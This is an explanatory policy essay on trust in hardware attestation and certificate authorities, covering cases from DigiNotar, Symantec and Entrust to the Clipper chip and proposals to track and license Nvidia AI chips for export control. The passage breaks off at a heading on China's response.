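Researchers forged AMD attestation reports in 2026 without physical access to the server. The first such attack, called Fabricked, came from ETH Zurich in April. According to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*), it worked every time but required control of firmware that cloud providers normally manage. AMD treated it as an ordinary vulnerability and listed firmware updates for three generations of processors. In September, *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack that could forge valid AMD reports.

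Firmware flaws are easier to recover from than physical ones. The chipmaker can release a fix, and relying parties can press reluctant owners to install it by refusing reports from processors without it.

Also in September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a physical attack that uses a device made from $159 worth of parts. The attacker needs a brief visit to install the device and can do everything else through software. On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers made their own virtual machine pass attestation as if it were running a trusted program. The forgery works even in Intel's stronger memory-protection mode.

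The Intel processor in this attack signs the false report itself, with a genuine key. As at DigiNotar, the attacker uses the key without stealing it, so issuing new keys wouldn't help. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD processors was more limited and that a simple software patch isn't feasible. Both companies again said the attack was outside their threat models.

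Neither company has announced a server processor that would solve the problem. In October 2026 Intel said it would drop SGX, the older of its two trusted execution environments, after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. Intel didn't give security as a reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. The change wouldn't help, because the attacks also work on TDX. Intel promises better attestation but hasn't given a date.

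AMD has announced chips that will not boot if somebody tampers with or removes their layer of sensors. They are adaptive chips for uses such as defence systems and data-centre networking, not server processors or GPUs. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof.

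### Vouching for whoever holds the machine

Blockchain networks were the quickest users to respond to the 2025 attacks. Many had let anyone with a valid attestation join. According to the Ritual employee's post, every network that published a response either already had further controls on who could join or added some. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches: checking that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, and accepting only listed processors known to be in safe places.

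Intel has also published a specification that lets a company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it weren't available when the Ritual employee wrote. An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to check that a particular provider controls a processor, but visiting every processor is hard on a large scale.

All these remedies supplement the processor's own report with someone's statement about who has the machine. This works if the statement comes from Google or another trusted company. It works badly for an export authority that suspects a Malaysian neocloud, because the neocloud itself would sign the statement. Independent witnesses would help more, but they are much like the inspectors that attestation was supposed to make less necessary.

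### Which keys can an authority replace?

Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because they controlled the list of authorities in their software. An authority that certifies chips could update its own verifier as quickly, but the chips would be much harder to change.

Suppose somebody extracts the identity key of chip 4471. Once the authority finds out, it can revoke the chip's certificate and reject further reports signed with that key. But Nvidia fuses the identity key into the GPU, so the chip can't get a new one. If a dishonest technician stole the key, the chip's innocent owner will fail every check until they replace the chip. The authority may also never find out about the theft, because reports signed with the stolen key look normal. Its best clue might be two reports that place chip 4471 in Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen in the same minute.

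Stealing a factory's key would be worse, because the thief could certify chips that don't exist. If the factory had certified 500,000 real chips, the authority would have to either reject them all or risk accepting fakes. It could avoid that choice if it kept its own list of every genuine chip's public key, like the verifier that Birkholz and colleagues describe. The list would have to be stored where an intruder couldn't reach it, unlike DigiNotar's logs.

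A stolen licensing key could be the hardest to recover from. In Petrie's 2025 design, the chip's public key can't be replaced, so a chip would accept the thief's licences for as long as it worked, much as MSI's PCs will accept firmware signed with the leaked key. Under the 2024 design, honest owners could install an update with a new public key, but a smuggler with a supply of forged licences would keep the old firmware.

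## How do authorities fail when nobody has broken in?

Browser makers stopped trusting Symantec and Entrust, two American companies that certified websites, because the companies' staff and partners issued certificates that broke the rules. Nobody had stolen either company's keys. An authority can also fail its users when its certificates expire, it closes a service, or a government intervenes.

### Careless issuance at Symantec

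Symantec owned some of the web's oldest certificate authorities, including VeriSign and Thawte. From 2009 to 2015, its staff tested their systems by issuing real certificates for other people's websites, including www.google.com, according to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a case file from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Anyone who got hold of such a certificate and its private key could have posed as the site.

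Symantec at first disclosed 23 of these certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more by searching the public transparency logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 2,622 that it had missed, of which 164 were for 76 registered domains and 2,458 were for domains that nobody had registered. The second group was less dangerous because there were no sites to imitate. Google told Symantec to log every new certificate publicly from June 2016.

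A second scandal broke in January 2017. Symantec had let four partner companies issue certificates in its name. Employees at CrossCert, in South Korea, had overridden warnings in Symantec's issuing system, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the record of overrides. Symantec relied on outside audits of its partners instead. CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, and another partner, Certsuperior, used an unlicensed auditor until 2016.

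Symantec replied that the audits couldn't have caught CrossCert's bad certificates, because CrossCert issued all of them before June 2012 or after June 2016, outside the audited year. If that is true, it is a good reason not to rely on audits alone. The browser makers weren't much more alert. Mozilla acknowledges that it raised no objection when Symantec's 2015 audits listed several failures, one of which was that unauthorised employees could issue certificates.

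Mozilla lists 127 confirmed bad certificates from CrossCert, while Google put the number of bad certificates at 30,000 or more. The four partners had issued roughly 30,000 certificates in total, about a third of them at CrossCert, so Google's figure probably includes every certificate whose checks nobody could now vouch for.

### Why Symantec's removal took 21 months

In March 2017 Google proposed phasing out Symantec's certificates instead of rejecting them at once. Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of the web certificates valid in January 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42 per cent of the checks that Firefox made. Google warned that the Firefox figure overstates the likely disruption because busy sites are counted many times. If Chrome had rejected all of Symantec's certificates overnight, people would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore warnings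 altogether. People also tend to blame the browser when a site fails in only one browser, which discourages browser makers from acting alone.

Choosing the dates was also hard. Markham (2017) writes in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* that he had proposed, on Mozilla's side, rejecting the oldest certificates starting in December 2017. Google ruled out its October release because sites needed more notice, and the next three because their preparation overlapped with the holidays, when many companies freeze system changes. It chose 17 April 2018 for certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec had to start logging every certificate it issued, and 23 October 2018 for the rest.

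In July 2018, 3.5 per cent of the top million websites still used certificates that browsers were about to reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. Shortly before the final step, the share was still well over 1 per cent, or more than 10,000 sites, although replacements were free. Mozilla postponed the step by one version of Firefox and conceded in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* that this put users at additional risk. Google went ahead but, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, blocked the certificates for a small percentage of users first and extended the block to everyone over several weeks.

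The whole process took 21 months, whereas browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days. Delay was harder to defend in DigiNotar's case because somebody was using its false certificates against real people, but DigiNotar was also much smaller than Symantec. Symantec's size gave it time to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, before the final block.

The browser makers also had interests at stake. Symantec had let a few large customers run their own authorities under its roots, and by April 2017 only Google and Apple were left in that programme. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) exempts a small number of independently run and audited authorities from the block, presumably including those two. The exemption was defensible, since Symantec's partners hadn't issued the exempted certificates. But any other customer would have had to persuade a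 browser maker to grant an exemption, while Google and Apple could decide on exemptions in their own browsers.

### Entrust and the missing link

Entrust's mistake looks minor by comparison. In March 2024 it learned that about 26,668 of its extended-validation certificates, for which an authority checks a company's legal identity, lacked a required link to its policies. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*, Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates, declined to revoke the existing ones and proposed changing the rule. It argued that the missing link didn't affect security and that mass revocation would hurt its customers. The rules allowed five days for revocation. Entrust eventually agreed to revoke the certificates, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55 per cent of them.

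Entrust was probably right about the link. The browser makers worried that an authority that argues about a harmless fault may also argue about a dangerous one. After earlier late revocations, Entrust had promised in 2020 to do better. Mozilla's Ben Wilson wrote that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from the ones it had already broken, according to Candid.Technology's *Mozilla to stop trusting Entrust's TLS certificates*.

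In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after a cut-off date, which Google later moved to 11 November to match a Chrome release. Mozilla chose 30 November. Customers had more than four months to find another supplier, and certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired. Chrome uses the timestamps in transparency logs to decide which certificates are old, so Entrust couldn't have evaded the cut-off by backdating certificates. Cloudflare (2024) reports that Entrust partnered with another authority, SSL.com, to keep supplying its customers. In January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

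A chip authority would share Symantec's weakness if it let several factories or contractors certify keys, because one careless contractor could wrongly certify chips under the authority's root. Checking identity should be easier for chips than for websites, since a factory has the chip in front of it when it installs the key, while a web authority has to establish that a distant applicant controls a domain. For signed models, Sigstore gives employees little opportunity to approve a bad application, because software checks the developer's login and anyone can inspect the log.

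Chrome was able to phase out Entrust by rejecting its new certificates and letting the old ones expire, but this approach would work badly for chips. In 2024, industry rules limited web certificates to 398 days, so the last Entrust certificates that Chrome accepted had to expire by December 2025. GPU certificates can last until the year 9999, so a verifier that lost confidence in a factory couldn't simply wait for the old ones to expire.

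### Microsoft's expiring certificates

Secure Boot, the system that PKfail undermined, also relies on certificates. In 2011, Microsoft issued the ones that most Windows PCs use, and they expire between June and October 2026. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the 2023 replacements still starts and operates normally.

The PC can no longer receive updates about new threats. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes two lists in the firmware, one of approved signers and programs and one of forbidden ones. The PC maker typically owns the top key, and both the maker and Microsoft can hold keys that change the lists. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw in an approved start-up program, Microsoft adds the program to the forbidden list. But a PC with only the 2011 key can't accept additions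 signed with the new key, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals how to verify Windows 11's Secure Boot update* (2026).

BlackLotus, malware that researchers discovered in 2023, exploited flaws in older Windows start-up programs to get past Secure Boot, even on fully updated PCs. If criminals find another flaw like that, a PC that missed the new certificates will keep accepting the vulnerable program.

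Most people did not have to do anything, because Windows installed the new certificates with its monthly updates. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* advises organisations with servers and connected devices to plan and test the change, and notes that some PCs needed a firmware update from their maker first. Computers on unsupported software did not get the new certificates, so the expiry did most harm to their owners, who were also the least likely to notice it. These computers include Windows 10 machines without extended support, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*.

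### Intel's closed service

In April 2025 Intel closed the service that checked attestations under the first version of SGX. That version used EPID, a signature scheme in which many processors share one public key. A relying party could tell that a genuine Intel processor had signed a report, but not which one. This protected owners' privacy, but the relying party had to send each report to Intel for checking.

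Intel told users to move to a newer scheme that lets them store Intel's certificates and run the verifier themselves. Users had to rewrite their attestation code, and some had to replace processors that were too old for the new scheme. From 2 April, software that still relied on the old service could no longer get its processor verified, even if the processor was sound. Nobody seems to have published a count of the systems that stopped working.

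In engineering terms, Secure Boot failed open, because PCs kept running with less protection, and Intel's old attestation failed closed. A chip that needs a licence would do more damage by failing closed, since its owner would lose the chip's computing power as well as proof of its condition. NVIDIA's remote verifier has the same weakness as Intel's old service. If NVIDIA closed it, customers would have to move to another arrangement or do without verdicts.

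A signed model is much less exposed. If the developer went out of business, the hospital could still check its copy against the saved signature and public key. For a signature made through Sigstore, the hospital would also have to save the log's proof and the root certificate.

### Kazakhstan's interception certificate

In July 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan began telling customers to install a root certificate from the government. Equipment on the network could then intercept a connection to, say, Facebook, present a certificate that the government's certificate authority had just made for that site, read the traffic and pass it on. A browser with the government's root certificate installed would show no warning.

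Researchers at the University of Michigan and elsewhere found that the system targeted 37 domains, with a focus on social media and communication services. It ran on and off for 21 days and stopped on 7 August. Two weeks later Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate in their browsers, even for people who had installed it.

The government called this a test. In December 2020 it tried again with a new certificate, calling it a cybersecurity exercise, and the browser makers blocked that certificate within two weeks. Kazakhstan may have read some people's traffic for a few weeks, but neither attempt gave it lasting access through these browsers. The country also didn't end up with its own list of trusted authorities, because people there kept using the same browsers as everyone else.

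### The dispute over Article 45

In 2021 the European Commission proposed revising eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification, so that browsers would have to recognise website certificates from authorities that member states had approved. Supporters wanted people to see which company ran a website. Some also disliked leaving the choice of authorities to a few American companies.

In November 2023, hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against Article 45 of the nearly final text. The article would have stopped browser makers from holding these authorities to security requirements beyond those in EU standards. The researchers feared that a government could use an approved authority to intercept traffic, as Kazakhstan had tried to do, and that browser makers would have no right to remove the authority.

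The law that came into force in May 2024 is a compromise. Browsers must recognise the approved certificates and display the owner's identity, but the preamble leaves browser makers free to decide how to secure connections. A browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach or a certificate's integrity may take precautions, but must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's approval in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

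The approved authorities therefore gained a right to have browsers display their identity checks, but apparently not a guaranteed place on the browsers' lists for encryption. Browsers can then use the same lists in Europe as in the rest of the world. Where the new limits apply, they would make it hard to discipline an authority like Entrust, which had a record of broken promises but no breach.

### Russia's national authority

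After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, several Western authorities stopped issuing certificates to sanctioned Russian organisations, and some revoked existing ones. In March Russia's digital ministry set up a national authority, which offered affected organisations free replacements. The Russian browsers Yandex and Atom accept its root certificate, but Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge don't. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, began moving its websites to the national certificates later that year and told customers to install the root certificate or switch to a Russian browser.

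The foreign authorities stopped serving sanctioned customers, as the law required. The banks had a substitute within weeks, so losing the service did not take their websites offline. The substitute is worse, because visitors with an ordinary browser see a security warning.

Trust did split along a national border this time, but only for part of the Russian web. Most Russian sites weren't under sanctions and could keep using foreign certificates, mainly from Let's Encrypt, a free American authority. The larger effect may be on the people who installed the national root, because this gave the Russian state the technical means to impersonate any website to them, which Kazakhstan had failed to get. There seems to be no public evidence that Russia has used this ability for mass interception.

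NVIDIA would be as exposed to US government orders as the Western authorities were to sanctions law. If the government told it to revoke the certificates of every GPU in some country, those GPUs would fail attestation everywhere. They would still compute, but their owners couldn't switch to another authority as Sberbank did, because none can vouch for the key inside an NVIDIA GPU in a way that NVIDIA's customers already accept.

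A state can order its citizens to install a new root in their browsers, as Kazakhstan did, but this method wouldn't work against a chip authority. A verifier abroad that trusts only NVIDIA's root would reject a fake GPU certified by anyone else.

### Who could discipline a chipmaker?

Browser makers could punish Symantec and Entrust because browser makers controlled the lists of accepted authorities and websites could switch to certificates from competitors. There were also several browser makers, so an authority couldn't survive by winning over just one of them.

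The browser makers didn't act as equals, though. Markham wrote that Mozilla would accept Google's date for the first step unless its community decided otherwise within days. Google complained that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced changes in advance.

NVIDIA, which certifies its own GPUs, has no such overseer. A cloud customer that thought NVIDIA had certified chips carelessly could reject them, but it couldn't ask a competing authority to certify the same chips. It would have to buy or rent another company's chips, which is far more expensive than changing a certificate.

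If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would come closest to the browser makers' position. It could refuse to accept NVIDIA's signed results as evidence that nobody has diverted a chip, and insist on audits. But if exporters already relied on those results for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, it would have the same reasons to delay that Google had with Symantec.

Model signing is more like the web. A developer can switch authorities and sign the same weights again, and a site that distributes models could stop accepting signatures from an authority it no longer trusted.

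A public log of every chip certificate would be easier to arrange than a rival authority, and it would let outsiders look for mistakes like those Google found within minutes at Symantec. For example, anyone who knew a factory's production figures could check whether it had certified more keys than it had made chips. NVIDIA might object that the log would reveal those figures to its competitors.

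## Whose interests do these authorities represent?

Americans have argued twice before about who should control a security chip inside somebody else's machine. In the 1990s the government tried and failed to hold the keys to the Clipper chip. A few years later a group of companies promoted trusted computing, mostly successfully. Nvidia's attestation works on the same principle as trusted computing.

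### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip that would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authority decrypt them. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, designed the chip and kept its encryption method secret. The scheme worked like this:

1. The maker gave each chip a secret key. NIST kept one half of the key, and the Treasury Department kept the other.
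2. Two phones agreed on a new key for each call and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. Each phone also sent a short field containing the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. A phone that didn't receive a valid field wouldn't decrypt the call.
4. Police who wanted to listen obtained both halves of the chip's key and used them to recover the key for the call.

Officials argued that strong encryption would otherwise let criminals evade lawful wiretaps. They also said that splitting the keys prevented abuse, because neither holder could decrypt a call alone. But both holders belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI. Manufacturers doubted that foreigners would buy phones that the U.S. government could tap.

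In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the field. After about 65,000 guesses, a computer could produce a fake field that the other phone would accept, and the police could not then recover the key. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and by 1996 the chip had failed.

Some critics call the Chip Security Act a second Clipper chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page for the bill from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, rejects the comparison because a location check needs only a software update, can't read anyone's data, and would be run openly by companies instead of secretly by the government. The first two reasons are good, but the third is weaker because the bill's June 2026 text would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of where each chip is and who uses it.

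The campaigners also write that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but it merely does not require them. Chip licensing would be closer to the Clipper chip, because an outsider would hold a key with power over the machine's owner. However, that key would stop the owner's work rather than expose it.

### Trusted computing

In 1999 Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to put a security chip in ordinary PCs. The chip stores keys and can attest to which software the PC starts. A music shop, for example, could refuse to send a song unless the PC proved it was running a player that prevents copying.

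Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge who became the scheme's best-known critic, argued that it would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies whose software ran on it. A word processor could encrypt documents so that competitors' programs couldn't open them, and its maker could then charge more because switching would be expensive. A court or government could also order the maker to stop its program from opening a particular document on any PC. Anderson pointed out that military engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break your security.

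Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the scheme "treacherous computing". He was concerned more with who controls a computer than with prices. He feared that PCs would run only operating systems that a company had authorised, which would exclude software that anybody may modify.

The companies replied that the chip was optional and did not itself block any program. It protected an owner's keys from malware, and it let an employer check that a laptop was healthy before allowing it onto the office network. David Safford of IBM added in 2002 that the chip was poorly suited to policing owners, because its designers hadn't protected it against physical attack by its owner. An export authority does want to police owners, and it has the same problem with today's chips.

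Both sides turned out to be partly right. Most new PCs contain such a chip, generally use it for things like disk encryption, and can still run free operating systems. On phones, however, some banking apps will not run if the owner has replaced the operating system.

### Why an owner override would defeat an export authority

In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override. The chip would still measure software and sign reports, but an owner physically at the machine could make it sign a false one.

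Suppose a bank's website accepts only one company's browser, and a customer prefers another. With the override, she can have her PC report the browser that the bank wants. Malware can't use the override remotely, so she and the bank would still find out if an intruder had changed her software. Schoen accepted that some uses would disappear, such as checking whether players of an online game were cheating, because they require proof that the computer's owner can't fake.

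An export authority also wants proof that a chip has no override. If it had one, a smuggler could load firmware without a licence check and report that the chip was running the approved version, and a developer could train a model on one dataset and certify that it had used another.

Altered firmware might defeat a delay check, even though the check depends on where the attestation key is and not on what software the chip reports. Nvidia's GPUs derive this key from their firmware measurements, so an owner who could run altered firmware under the approved firmware's identity might be able to copy the key out. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could then respond to the check in place of a chip in China.

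Schoen's remedy, an owner override, would also harm the hospital that rents a chip for its patient records. He was thinking of home PCs, whose owners are also their users. A rented chip belongs to the cloud company, which could use the override to lie to the hospital. A report that the owner can't alter can protect the hospital, which asks for the report and can take its records elsewhere if it doesn't like the answer. The same kind of report can also be used to police the owner of a tracked chip, who has to supply it to an authority that somebody else chose.

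### The national-security case

Supporters of chip tracking want an authority that protects the United States rather than a neutral one, and they have a serious argument for that preference.

Advanced chips are among the few AI inputs that a government can count and stop at a border. Representative Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, warned in 2025 that China's military might be using large arrays of chips to design weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Freight News. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power, so export licensing alone fails to control a large share of it.

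BIS doesn't have the staff to close that gap by inspection. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, has said that the smuggling it catches may be "just the tip of the iceberg", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*. Chip sellers have little reason to close the gap themselves, because they earn the same from a chip wherever it ends up.

Supporters can also answer the complaint that foreigners have no vote. A country that sells fighter jets expects to limit where the buyer may take them, and few people think the buyer should have a veto. A neocloud in Malaysia that dislikes tracking can decline to buy the chips. Tracking may even help an honest neocloud, because officials who can't tell honest buyers from smugglers have to restrict a whole region, and they could approve more sales if they could check where chips are. The burden would be light, since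 a delay check shows only roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it computes.

This argument has persuaded people with different politics. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backs the bill, as does Dorsey, a former analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Dorsey argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) that Nvidia already offers location monitoring and that the only thing missing is a requirement to use it.

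Some of the supporting evidence is poor. As an example of the Chinese military using American chips, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites a company that paid $140 million because its chip software had powered simulations of hypersonic missiles. That case was about software, and a location check on AI chips wouldn't have prevented it. The group also says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, but Huawei shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill.

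The former congressman who wrote that piece shares the goal of keeping sensitive technology from China's military but thinks tracking would backfire. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US rules. He expects buyers of AI chips to avoid American products too.

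His Huawei figure doesn't show that this has begun, because those sales were inside China, where the US and Chinese governments have both restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips. The United States can impose tracking and keep its customers as long as buyers in countries like Malaysia or Brazil can't get a good enough chip from someone else. Once they can, each extra condition gives them another reason to switch.

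### Is the US government a single interest?

Congress has pushed harder for chip tracking than the White House has. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for exploring location verification, but by November 2026 it still hadn't endorsed the three chip bills in the defence package. It had, however, added provisions against Chinese use of overseas data centres to one of the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

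President Trump is also close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he never gave her confidential information and doesn't believe she was a spy. He was back after 11 days, and Eastland reports that Trump helped engineer his return. The Korea Times reports that Jensen Huang told senators he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago.

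Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had also called Kessler in 2025 to ask about the Megaspeed investigation, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. Nvidia says its contacts with the Commerce Department were meant to provide information and help stop smuggling.

None of this proves that anybody bought a decision. But under the Chip Security Act, Kessler's department would decide whether Nvidia's own checks were good enough, so the department's independence matters as much as the bill's wording.

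### What Nvidia has said about smuggling and tracking

Nvidia would gain from a tracking rule that made its software the standard. But it would lose sales that depend on a lack of close scrutiny, and perhaps some honest customers who don't want to be monitored. Its public statements have changed a good deal since 2025.

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In early October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had, Infobae reports. In December 2026 Huang acknowledged the smuggling, first to House members and then in public.

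Warren accused Jensen Huang of lying. "It was not a lie," he answered, adding that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). That answer is narrower than the claim he was defending, which covered every customer. He also told senators that he had learned of the federal investigation into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" (Los Angeles Times, *I need to be more careful*, 2026). He knew about the investigation when he said there was no evidence, although an investigation isn't proof of smuggling.

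Nvidia's position on whether tracking is possible is also unclear. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said in December 2025 that new software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers, and the company had already demonstrated it privately. Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group of US chipmakers that includes Nvidia, told Congress that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

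Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said of chip tracking, in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that they never put it in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Former congressional staff, however, told Semafor that Nvidia had said in 2025 that chip tracking couldn't be done and that any tracking would be easy to fool, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which reposts the story.

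The December 2025 demonstration is better evidence than either set of recollections, because Nvidia itself described the feature. It doesn't fully refute the trade group, because software that can locate the chips of willing customers may still fail against an owner who is trying to cheat. But Nvidia knew more about the technology than the trade group's letter suggested to Congress.

Lawmakers who interviewed Huang and Teter came away doubting that anyone at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Huang pointed to Teter, who said he wasn't really the person responsible, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Freedom Bunker repeats a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's disclosure to the government of its sales to Megaspeed omitted about 50,000 chips. If that is right, a chip registry built on Nvidia's sales records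 could have omitted those chips too, and signatures would not have revealed the gap.

Nvidia has also made promises to Beijing. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020, it attached seven conditions, two of them confidential. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, says Teter revealed a secret promise not to move certain technology to the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, it isn't clear which technology the promise covered, whether it was one of the two confidential conditions, or whether it still applies. A government relying on Nvidia as a verifier would want to know what else the company had promised to others.

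### The Hugging Face purchase

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, for $12.9 billion. The deal still needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The company that certifies most AI chips would then own the site where most developers publish and download open weights.

A host can influence which models people trust without holding a signing key. It can decide whether to show a signature beside a model, whether a developer has to name the model's parent, and which models appear first in a search. In February 2026 Hugging Face also took on the team behind llama.cpp, according to Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face*. That program is closely tied to GGUF, the format of the quantized models that Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild. Nvidia would therefore employ people who could make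 a real improvement to the format by adding the missing build records.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that Huang has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Tobias Mann, a columnist at The Register, doubts that this is enough. According to Diario TI's summary of his argument, Nvidia could keep the site formally open and still favour its own hardware through better documentation, earlier compatibility or subsidised computing.

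The Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to unnamed sources cited in Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers*. Such an inquiry doesn't show wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

There is no sign that Nvidia plans to make its GPUs refuse unsigned models or to remove those models from Hugging Face. It also has a commercial reason not to, because free models give people something to run on its chips. But buying Hugging Face would remove an independent check. If Nvidia certified a GPU carelessly and a model's training certificate depended on that GPU, Nvidia would own the site best placed to reject the certificate.

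### Who pays, and who has no say?

| Party | Control over the authority | What it would pay or give up | Voice in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Writes the law and can give Nvidia orders | BIS staff time | Decides |
| Nvidia | Holds the root key and runs the main verifier | Engineering work and some sales | Lobbying |
| Other US chip and cloud companies | Little over Nvidia's checks | Compliance costs and perhaps foreign deals | Lobbying |
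| Location-verification firms | Could run the landmark servers | Nothing: they would be paid | Lobbying |
| Cloud customers | Can sometimes choose the verifier | Data about their GPUs and perhaps higher prices | As buyers |
| Foreign neoclouds | None | Monitoring, inspections and some tenants | As buyers, or through their governments |
| Open-model developers | Hold their own signing keys | Little while signing is voluntary | Can move to another host |
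| Chinese companies | None | Access to chips | Only through Beijing |

The Semiconductor Industry Association represents companies that would have to pay for tracking. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full review of feasibility and standards before any mandate. Its members' interests differ. AMD would face the same duties as Nvidia without Nvidia's market share, and Microsoft and OpenAI could find it harder to build data centres abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

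Nvidia has also lobbied on its own behalf. Senator Jim Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million fighting an earlier Banks bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Eastland reports that the campaign had White House support and succeeded. Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill.

Firms that sell location verification have the opposite incentive to Nvidia's, because a mandate would create demand for their product. Congress should treat their assurances that the technology is ready as cautiously as Nvidia's doubts. But they have much less money at stake. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that landmark servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year, while Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to China in the three months to October 2026.

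AI safety groups don't sell chips, and many want governments to be able to check what AI developers are doing. Chip tracking would make that a little easier. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's case to Congress is almost entirely about keeping America ahead of China. A group that hopes to slow dangerous AI development everywhere and a senator who wants to keep America ahead can support the same bill, but they would want different things from the authority once it existed.

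The experts and journalists on this side also have ties to one another. Transformer, which has reported favourably on location checks, discloses that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute. Petrie, whose licensing designs would need an authority to run them, works at the institute. These ties don't make anyone's engineering wrong, and Transformer was right to disclose the funding.

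Large cloud companies may want tracking for their own reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet tracks the AI chips in its data centres to protect them from theft. Alphabet chose to do this and keeps the results, whereas a foreign neocloud would have to send its results to someone else.

A neocloud in Kuala Lumpur would face the tightest restrictions and have the least influence over them. It already has to run Nvidia's monitoring software and may need a US licence for tenants it signed years ago. It has no representation in Congress, and if Nvidia's verifier wrongly fails its GPUs, it has no other authority to turn to. Its best hope is that the Malaysian government raises the matter with the US government.

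People who buy second-hand chips are in an even weaker position, because they may be bound by conditions that only the first buyer agreed to. The fighter-jet argument therefore does not fit them well. A fair scheme would at least publish its reasons for failing a chip and let the owner appeal to somebody other than Nvidia.

Open-model developers now have the most freedom. Each can sign its models with its own key and upload the same files elsewhere if a host treats it badly. They would lose that freedom if a law or a large cloud company allowed only models signed by approved developers. A lone developer who releases a fine-tuned model under a pseudonym would struggle to get approved, so established companies would face less competition.

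### China's response

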